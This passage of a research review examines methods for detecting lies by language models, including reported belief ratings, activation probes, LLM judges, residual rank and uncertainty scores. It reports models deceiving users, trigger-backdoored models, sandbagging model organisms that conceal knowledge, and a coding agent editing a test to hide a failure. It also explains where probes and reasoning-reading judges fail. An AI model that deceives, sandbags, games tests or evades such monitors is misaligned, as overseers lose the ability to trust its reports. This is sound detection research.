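| GLM, MASK | 0.26 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.825 |

Reported belief detected deception better than commitment did. For Qwen, commitment had an AUROC of 0.732 on DeceptionBench and 0.723 on MASK. The size of the gap between the two ratings also detected deception less well than belief alone. P(True) nearly matched reported belief for Qwen on MASK, with an AUROC of 0.856, but did worse in the other three cases.

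Token probability was also a weaker signal than reported belief for both models. Asad and colleagues averaged it over the whole response, including the reasoning and the ratings, so the few words that stated the falsehood would have had little effect on the average. Averaging over those words alone might give a different result.

GPT-OSS didn't fit the pattern of low belief in deceptive answers. It gave few deceptive answers without being asked to deceive, and on DeceptionBench its average belief under the neutral prompt was 0.78 for those answers and 0.76 for others. Low belief had an AUROC of only 0.600 there, compared with 0.754 for low token probability. Both AUROCs are uncertain because they are based on about 30 deceptive answers.

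Asad and colleagues also report AUROCs of up to 0.99 when they pool these answers with the requested falsehoods, but they note that this figure may partly reflect differences between the prompts. A score can look like a good lie detector because it tracks whether the prompt contained an instruction to lie.

### What low belief can and cannot separate

A model's low reported belief in its answer exposes a lie only if the model answers the question about belief more honestly than the original question. Qwen and GLM often did so. A model with a strong reason to hide the truth could rate its false answer as almost certainly correct.

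The model might also rate an answer low just because the instructions or incentives are still in the conversation. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed each model the question and its own answer in a fresh conversation, without the earlier instructions. For deception that arose under the neutral prompt, Qwen's and GLM's average belief ratings were 0.16 to 0.56 for the deceptive answers and 0.77 to 0.81 for the others. The low ratings therefore didn't depend entirely on the original prompt, although the answer's wording could still have given the model a clue.

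GPT-5-Nano's labels probably favoured the method somewhat. Its instructions required clear evidence that an answer was deliberately misleading. That evidence often comes from reasoning in which a model acknowledges the truth, and such a model is also likely to report low belief. People who labelled some of the same answers agreed with 94% of GPT-5-Nano's deception flags, excluding cases they found unclear. Labels from three other language models given the same instructions matched between 70% and 82% of GPT-5-Nano's labels on 600 answers.

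The comparison group contained every answer that GPT-5-Nano didn't flag, so the AUROCs don't measure how well low belief separates lies from honest guesses. A model may also rate its honest guess at a date as probably wrong.

Commitment is a poorer detector, but it matters for how people respond to a falsehood. Asad and colleagues showed participants pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt, without the ratings, and asked which they would be more likely to follow. The participants chose the answer with the higher commitment in 78% of comparisons.

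Training can raise commitment without changing belief. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on about 22,000 ethical scenarios in which the target response was always the unethical option. The data contained no ratings and no instructions to deceive. Commitment under the neutral prompt then rose by about 0.10 on DeceptionBench and MASK, while average belief stayed nearly the same. The fine-tuned model also recognised its own deceptive answers at least as often as before.

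### False answers trained to a trigger

Reported belief failed on models trained to give false answers in response to a trigger. Asad and colleagues took their examples from Liars' Bench, a collection of lie-detection tests by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025). It includes models trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly if the user's message contains a woman's name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Without the trigger, the models answer normally.

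Asad and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and trigger, with 200 triggered and 200 ordinary questions for each. They kept the six that produced enough usable ratings and in which the model correctly answered at least 90% of the ordinary questions but at most 60% of the triggered ones. This gave them 877 false answers.

Two of the six were versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B that reacted to a woman's name. Their average belief in the false answers was 0.844 and 0.866, and their commitment was also high. In the Qwen version, belief, commitment and token probability all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, so none of them separated false answers from true ones better than guessing would.

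Asad and colleagues write that these models behave as though they believe the false answers. This is possible, but the same models answered ordinary questions correctly, so the training hadn't replaced the true answers everywhere. The trigger was also still in the prompt when the models gave their ratings, and it may have set off an automatic response that affected the ratings too. Smith and colleagues raise a third possibility, that such a model learns to treat the trigger as changing which answer is right. High reported belief is consistent with all three explanations, but it isn't evidence that the model knew it was saying something false.

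### Follow-up questions and activation probes

Other methods try to detect lying without relying on the model's own rating. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a model yes-or-no questions on unrelated subjects after it gave an answer, hoping that a model that had just lied would respond differently from one that had told the truth. They trained a classifier on how much more probable "yes" was than "no" for each question. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told to achieve a goal.

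Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the activations of a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the published code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the intended method used the average score of each response. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive responses in a roleplaying test.

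Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared both methods with two others. The first, Did-You-Lie, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and applies a probe to the activations at the "yes" or "no". Because the probe uses the activations rather than the word, it can detect a lie even when the model denies lying. The second is a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the answer and any written reasoning but not the instructions that may have caused the lie. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.

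In the first round of tests, the researchers prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They used 64 prompts, including roleplay, pressure and direct instructions, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. Half of the prompts also told the model to maintain its lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71).

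For the second round, the researchers trained 13 model organisms from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. One kind invents academic citations when asked about AI safety. Another makes deliberate mistakes on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. Two more treat the user as a man or as a woman, respectively, without disclosing it. When the researchers asked the one that treats the user as a woman to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée", but when they asked whether the user was male or female, it answered that it had no information.

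The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest. Random guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies, reported median | Prompted lies, the two original Qwen models | Trained lies, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.84 and 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.88 and 0.93 | 0.65 |
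| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.76 and 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | – | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |

(Cooney and colleagues describe the reported medians as coming from the same models as the trained versions, but their detailed results for those two models give the figures in the third column. On either basis, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning lose most of their accuracy.)

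The drop is smaller in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, compared with 0.91 on prompted ones. It often scored a lie higher than an honest answer, but the threshold no longer fell between them. The researchers had set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses would trigger the detector. It would be hard to choose a better threshold without known lies from the model under investigation.

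### Separating the effect of training from the kind of lie

The trained models differed from the prompted ones both in being fine-tuned and in lying about their own behaviour or knowledge instead of trivia. To separate these effects, Cooney and colleagues also prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. Balanced accuracy on these prompted lies was 0.50 for the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and 0.51 for the unrelated-questions method. Both methods therefore failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning.

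The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 in the same test, so fine-tuning probably caused most of its drop on the trained versions. This doesn't show how the probe would do on lies that emerge during ordinary training. To create these model organisms, the researchers wrote a prompt describing each hidden behaviour, collected answers and reasoning from a model given that prompt, had another model edit them slightly, and trained the Qwen models on the results without the prompt. The trained models may therefore still resemble prompted ones more than a naturally deceptive model would.

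### Why the judge's score is flattering

The judge's 0.82 comes from models that the researchers had taught to discuss their hidden beliefs in their reasoning. The researchers had also discarded answers whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. Every lie in the test therefore came with written evidence the judge could read. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the judge an advantage.

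The judge did badly when it had no reasoning to read. On prompted lies, it scored 0.53 with Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without first writing out its reasoning, and at least 0.92 with most of the models that write out their reasoning. Without the reasoning, a judge must rely on clues in the answer or on its own knowledge of the facts. If it relies on its own knowledge, it is only checking facts, and could flag a false answer without showing that the model was lying.

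Smith and colleagues warn against treating written reasoning as the final test of deception. If researchers label an answer deceptive only when the model writes about the deception in its reasoning, they will count every other lie as honest. A detector could then get a perfect score by recognising sentences about deceiving someone. Current models find it hard to carry out complex deception without writing out a plan, but later models may need to write less or may learn to hide their plans.

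### A claim of perfect detection

Against these mixed results, one preprint reports almost perfect scores. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, proposes that lying about a known fact leaves a conflict in a model's activations. He measures it with the residual rank, which describes how varied the activations are. For each layer, he arranges the activations for all tokens in a matrix and calculates its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the strength of the matrix's main directions. The residual rank is

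RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σ)

For example, if the eight strongest directions make up 84% of the total, the residual rank is 0.16. Nyoma averages this value over the layers.

In Nyoma's first experiment, one small GPT-2 model answered correctly unless the question contained a trigger, and another had learned only wrong answers. When the trigger was present, the first model gave the same false answers as the second, but its residual rank was 0.165, compared with 0.077 for the second. Nyoma concludes that the first model was lying and the second was wrong. However, only the first model's prompt contained the trigger, so the difference in rank could come from the trigger or from having learned two answers to every question. A model trained this way may also have learned an automatic response to the trigger rather than a lie.

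Nyoma then tested three ordinary chat models with up to 7 billion parameters. A roleplay instruction made them give false answers to questions they could answer correctly. The false answer had the higher residual rank in every pair, with 18, 40 and 34 pairs for the three models. He calls this "label-free", but the method starts from a pair known to contain one true answer and one lie. An investigator who has only the false answer cannot make that comparison.

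The roleplay prompts were also longer than the plain questions. For one model, Nyoma lengthened the plain questions by repeating the word "Note:". This raised their average residual rank from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 for lies. This is only a partial control, because repeated filler adds tokens but little of the variety that a real instruction adds.

A bluffing game gives stronger evidence. The prompt told the model to make the user believe something false but didn't specify the falsehood. Nyoma compared the answers with those from a prompt of similar length that told the model to help a teammate. The lies again had a higher residual rank in every pair (24 pairs for one model and 11 for another). They remained perfectly separable from the truthful answers when the prompt also told the model to hide its deception. But the two prompts still contained opposite instructions,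 so the measure may detect an instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself.

Nyoma acknowledges that honest mistakes also had a raised residual rank on the smallest chat model. Applying a probe trained on one model to another worked well at first, but one AUROC fell from 0.96 to almost 0 when he controlled for prompt length. Nobody has yet trained a model to lower its residual rank while lying. Cooney and colleagues tested probes that also did well on prompted lies but failed on trained ones, so the residual rank would need to pass a similar test on trained lies.

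### What counts as a lie in the tests

Testing a lie detector requires examples known to be lies. Smith and colleagues argue that these are hard to obtain because the same false output could be a lie, an implanted belief or a conditioned response.

Mixing lies with conditioned responses can distort a detector's score in either direction. Suppose a test labels 100 false answers as lies, but 50 of them are conditioned responses. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 50 and clear every honest answer, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A detector that recognised only the trigger would flag the 50 conditioned responses and none of the lies, but it could also score 0.75.

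Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For some, the creators had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The creators of one set, which underperforms on tests unless the prompt contains a password, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming. For the trigger-trained models in Liars' Bench, the creators tested the models on triggers that weren't in the training data, which rules out simple memorisation. Cooney and colleagues reply that the models could still have learned a reflex to a category of triggers, such as women's names.

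A model's own statements don't settle the matter either. Many of these model organisms are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B. When Cooney and colleagues questioned the ordinary Llama model, which nobody had trained to have a hidden objective, it falsely confessed to having one four times in answer to 22 questions. The same confession from a fine-tuned version would therefore be weak evidence that it knew about its hidden objective.

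In another part of Liars' Bench, the model answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge after being told that a correct answer will help the user build a biological weapon. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model otherwise answers that question correctly. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of this test on Gemma 3 27B. The model often chose a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan, which someone trying to deceive the user would not do.

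Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama's answers in this part of the benchmark, and it disagreed with the key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A wrong key could make a sincere, correct answer look like a lie, though the checking model may have made mistakes too.

### Evidence that a model holds a belief

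Researchers who implant a known belief still have to check that the model has adopted it. Slocum and colleagues found that this depends on the claim and the method used to implant it. Probes can help with the check, but if a researcher uses a probe to show that a model believes something and then tests a similar probe on the model's lies, the result is partly circular.

Cooney and colleagues describe a more general form of this circularity. Showing that a model is lying requires showing that it believes something else, which is already a kind of lie detection. Any test set therefore leaves out lies that nobody knows how to detect. The researchers think current detectors are far from being able to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal". They think a detector could still help as one of several tools in an investigation, even if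 it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying.

Tasks that depend on a belief without asking about it give stronger evidence that a model holds it. For example, learning only to deny knowing the user's gender would not explain why a model chose the feminine form in the French translation. On new tasks of this kind, the gender models by Cooney and colleagues used the trained gender 60% of the time with the older Qwen version and 78% with the newer one. Liars' Bench's version of the male model did so 49% of the time, and an earlier model trained to treat users as women still treated them as men 23% of the time. A task can usually be done without using the belief, so even a model that firmly held it wouldn't reach 100%.

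For the same reason, Smith and colleagues suggest looking at a model's actions. When a model contradicts itself in conversation, it may be unclear which statement reflects its belief. A model that writes software or uses other tools also takes actions that can conflict with what it says. If a coding agent reports that all tests pass just after editing one to hide a failure, the edit suggests that it had information its report left out. But the agent may only have learned during training that such edits earn rewards.

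## What a low uncertainty score says about honesty

Honest and lying models can both give steady answers. A low uncertainty score would still be evidence of honesty if honest models got low scores more often than lying ones. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which honest models score low divided by the rate at which lying models do. Multiplying the prior odds that a model is honest by this ratio gives the odds after seeing a low score, so a ratio above 1 makes honesty more likely and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

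Suppose an honest model knows the answers to 70% of a test's questions. It gets low uncertainty scores on 95% of those, and on 20% of the questions it can't answer, because its guesses sometimes agree. Its overall rate of low scores is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5%. Suppose a second model lies for a goal that only one answer to each question serves, and gets low scores on 95% of the questions. The likelihood ratio for a low score, honest to lying, is 72.5/95, or 0.76.

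A low score therefore makes lying slightly more likely. If the two models were equally likely at the start, the chance of honesty falls from 50% to 43%. A high score has a larger effect in the other direction. High scores come from honest doubt, which this liar's answers rarely involve, so the honest model gets one on 27.5% of the questions and the liar on 5%. That ratio of 5.5 raises the chance of honesty from 50% to 85%.

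The same low score can be good evidence that an answer is true, even though it slightly lowers the chance that an unfamiliar model is honest. Suppose we already know that the first model is honest, and that it is right when it knows the answer and wrong when it guesses. Then 66.5 of every 72.5 low-scoring answers are right, so a low score raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 92%.

These results depend on how much the honest model knows. If it knew 98% of the answers, it would score low on 93.5% of the questions, and the ratio would be 0.98, which is almost no evidence either way. On a question it couldn't answer, the ratio would be 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. Consistent answers about something a model had no way to learn are therefore suspicious, although an implanted belief could produce them too. An honest model might also reply "I don't know" in every sample, and those matching replies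 would score low too. If the first model did this whenever it lacked an answer, its overall rate would rise to 96.5% and the ratio to 1.02.

Asking more questions doesn't remove this dependence. If the scores on different questions are independent, the liar has a 36% chance of getting 20 low scores in a row, while the honest model that knows 70% of the answers has only a 0.16% chance. Such a run is strong evidence of lying if these are the only two possibilities. But an honest model that knew 98% of the answers would have a 26% chance, so the run could simply mean that the model is well informed.

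When an outside source has already shown that a model's steady answer is false, the model may be lying or may have an implanted belief. If lies and implanted beliefs each produce low uncertainty scores 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a low score doesn't favor either explanation. Only other evidence, such as reported belief, could distinguish them.

### Ten witnesses and ten samples

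Ten matching answers seem convincing partly because they resemble ten witnesses who tell the same story. Suppose police ask ten people which of two cars ran a red light, and both cars are equally likely at first. Each witness is right 60% of the time, and none has influenced another. Each report that names a car multiplies the odds that it ran the light by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If all ten name the same car, the odds that they are right are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

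Suppose a model has a memory of the event that is 60% likely to be right, and it repeats that memory in ten samples. The odds that the memory is right are 1.5 to 1, the same as after one sample, because the other nine samples show only that the model keeps giving this answer.

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis explained why agreement can be persuasive, using the example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" (quoted in Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He reasoned that a false witness could choose from very many stories, so several false witnesses would be unlikely to choose the same one. Repeated sampling detects confabulations for the same reason. The reasoning fails when something other than the truth determines the story, such as a sales target, an implanted belief or a false document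 in the prompt.

Philosophers usually express the independence of two witnesses as a pair of equations. If *A* is the claim, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two witnesses' reports that *A* is true, then

P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *A*) = P(*E*₂ | *A*)

P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, not *A*) = P(*E*₂ | not *A*)

This condition means that once we know whether the claim is true, the first report doesn't help us predict the second. Repeated samples violate it. In the example with the model's memory, the second sample has a 40% chance of asserting the claim if it is false, but a 100% chance if the first sample has also asserted it.

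Samples are independent in another sense, because the software draws each one without regard to the others. Once we know the model's probabilities for a prompt, one sample doesn't help predict the next. Repeated samples are therefore good evidence of how the model tends to answer, but they aren't separate evidence about the world.

Independence isn't enough either. Olsson proved in 2002 that, under the two equations above, agreement among independent witnesses can't support a story if no single witness has any credibility. A report that leaves the odds unchanged multiplies them by 1, and ten such reports still multiply them by 1. This contradicts Laurence BonJour's 1985 argument that such agreement could support the story. Poston (2021) argues in *Coherence & Confirmation* that results of this kind have important limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the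 proof depends on a probabilistic framework that some other theories of coherence don't share.

If the car dealer's chatbot tells every buyer that the car has never been in an accident, whether or not that is true, its denial has no credibility. A buyer learns nothing about the car from the denial, even if the chatbot repeats it ten times.

Coherence isn't a dependable measure of truth, even when witnesses are credible and independent. Bovens and Hartmann showed in 2003 that, for some pairs of stories with several claims each, which story is more likely to be true depends on how reliable the witnesses are. A measure based only on how well the claims fit together will therefore rank some pairs wrongly. The theorem is about different sets of claims, so it doesn't apply directly to ten copies of one answer, but it supports the same caution about interpreting agreement without separate evidence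 of the source's reliability.

Treating agreement among samples as evidence of truth can also make a model's answers worse. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and return the most frequent one. But if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 65 samples is right only about 5% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it tested. It also found that neither agreement among a few samples nor the entropy of the model's tokens could identify the problems on which voting would help.

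### What a filter leaves behind

Uncertainty scores are often more useful for sorting answers than for judging models. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and filtering out the answers with high scores removes 80% of the false answers that vary between samples and 10% of all other answers.

| Type of answer | Before filtering | Removed | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 800 | 80 | 720 |
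| False, varies between samples | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| False, stable | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 205 | 795 |

The filter cuts the error rate from 20% to 9.4%, but stable falsehoods grow from 25% to 60% of the remaining errors. Their share of all the remaining answers also rises slightly, from 5.0% to 5.7%, because the filter removes many other answers and hardly any of these. Even a filter of the same kind that removed every varying error would leave an error rate of 5.9%, made up entirely of stable falsehoods.

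Such a filter is good for deciding which answers a person should check first. Of the 205 answers it removed, 125 (61%) are false, so a reviewer would find errors there about three times as fast as in a random selection. But a reviewer who checked only those answers would see five of the 50 stable falsehoods.

Finding the others means checking some of the 795 answers that passed. If a reviewer compared 50 of them at random with an outside source, the chance of finding at least one stable falsehood would be about 95%, but it is that high only because 45 remain. If the only stable falsehood were a single planted claim, the same check would find it about 6% of the time.

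### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A developer who trusts uncertainty scores might train a model to lower them. Researchers have done something similar to improve mathematical reasoning without an answer key. They use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The simplest version samples several answers to a problem, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the answers that match it.

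A method called EMPO rewards each answer by the share of samples that have the same meaning. If four of ten samples share a meaning, each of those four receives a reward of 0.4. Discrete semantic entropy is calculated from the same shares, so a model can get a higher reward from EMPO by lowering its semantic entropy.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where a majority-vote reward leads. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer, and let β set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best possible update gives a new probability *p*′ such that

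*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *e*^(1/β) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With β at 1, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72. An answer that starts at 40% rises to 64% after one update and 99% after five. The calculation is the same whether the answer is true or false. Real training takes smaller steps, and the proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same and that every step makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that this kind of reward pushes the most likely answer towards certainty, even if that answer is false.

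He, Zuo and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, using majority voting as the reward. Early on, this improved its results on competition problems as much as training with the correct answers did. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Adjusting the settings only delayed this decline, and even the most stable combination broke down after about 1,000 training steps.

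They also trained the model on 25 problems separately, this time rewarding low entropy. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it already favored, whether right or wrong. On two it moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and on one it did the opposite.

Other researchers have found even clearer cases of models giving consistent but inaccurate answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that, after training on majority votes, did much worse at mathematics but about as well as before on programming and general tasks. The paper suggests that the model had learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final answer box, while its reasoning stayed largely intact. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. After training for agreement, it mostly chose the same letter for different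 questions, so repeated sampling on any one question would show little disagreement.

A bonus for varied answers could prevent this collapse, and a large enough bonus could reverse it. In one version of the training, a bonus large enough to prevent the collapse was too small to reverse it.

Some evidence also favours rewarding certainty. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that training models to lower their entropy improved their scores across several model families and sets of questions. Some of the largest gains came from mathematics models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, so those gains may not reflect better reasoning. But models that already followed instructions improved too. Accuracy and confidence were strongly correlated in the paper's experiments, and one would expect the method to work when they are.

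Sharpening a model's answers can help even when the training answers are wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues trained their model on each of six problems where the sample with the highest reward was usually wrong. The model still learned to solve two problems outside the training set that it had got wrong before.

None of these experiments trained a model that was lying to achieve a goal, but the formula suggests that a reward for consistency would strengthen whichever answer is already more common, whether it is true or false. Suppose a model tells the same lie in 70% of its samples and the truth in the rest. With β at 1, three full updates would raise the lie to 98% and lower the entropy from 0.61 to 0.10 nats, removing most of the disagreement that could have exposed the lie. If the model had instead started with the truth in 70% of its samples, the same training would have nearly eliminated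 the lie.

Researchers have proposed several safeguards. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that models came to optimise consistency instead of correctness, and suggests stopping training early or choosing the order of the training problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, but notes that the reward still comes from the model's own answers. Rewards based on outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, avoid that problem where they are available. He, Zuo and colleagues found early signs that such rewards don't lead to the same collapse.

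Choosing between models by their uncertainty scores can favour dishonesty even without any training. In the first example, 95% of the liar's scores are low, compared with 72.5% of the honest model's, so a developer who picked the model with more low scores would pick the liar. Checking the answers against known facts would help avoid this, as long as the check included subjects the model had a reason to lie about.

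A score that falls during development is also hard to interpret, because reinforcement learning can lower it as a side effect. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of a model's first token fell steadily during this training. More generally, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Uncertainty is Fragile* that training can change a model's uncertainty score without changing its preferred answer.

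### The case for keeping the score

Uncertainty scores might still belong in an honesty assessment, because they can expose improvised lies and half-learned falsehoods.

Yuan and colleagues gave language models everyday dilemmas and found that rewording a dilemma often changed a deceptive recommendation into an honest one, but rarely did the reverse. When another model read the reasoning with the decision removed, it correctly predicted 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones, about as many as by guessing. Repeated questioning might therefore reveal an instability that someone reading the reasoning would miss.

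Lies can also change within a conversation. In the experiment by Vaugrante and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview gave 83 deceptive answers to follow-up questions after an earlier lie, and 33 of them were inconsistent with that lie.

But if a model improvises its lies, the meaning of the score is reversed. Suppose such a model gets a low score on only 10% of the questions. The table adds it to the two models from the first example, again with invented numbers.

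| Score | Honest model | Liar with one useful answer | Liar who improvises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.5% | 95% | 10% |
| High | 27.5% | 5% | 90% |

A low score multiplies the odds of honesty by 7.25 if the alternative is the improvising liar, but by 0.76 if it is the liar with one useful answer. If both kinds exist, a low score raises the odds of honesty only when fewer than about 74% of the liars have a single useful answer. Nobody has measured that share, and it probably changes with the question, since a liar can't improvise on a yes-or-no question.

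Token probabilities have a similar problem. Asad and colleagues found that instructions to lie affected these probabilities differently in different models, so neither a rise nor a fall is a general sign of lying.

A high score is also a weak sign of a half-learned falsehood, because ordinary ignorance produces high scores too and is much more common. Suppose 1% of a model's answers involve such a falsehood, and 90% of those answers get a high score, compared with 27.5% of the rest. An answer with a high score would then have only a 3.2% chance of involving a half-learned falsehood, up from 1%.

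One way to rule out ignorance is to ask the same question with and without a reason to lie. Suppose the car dealer's chatbot admits the crash in all ten samples when it has no sales target, but denies it in seven of ten when it has one. The entropy of its answers rises from 0 to 0.61 nats, and lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

But anyone who reads those 20 answers will see the contradiction without calculating the entropy. If the chatbot denied the crash in all ten samples with the sales target, the entropy would be 0 in both conditions, but a reader would still see that the answer had changed.
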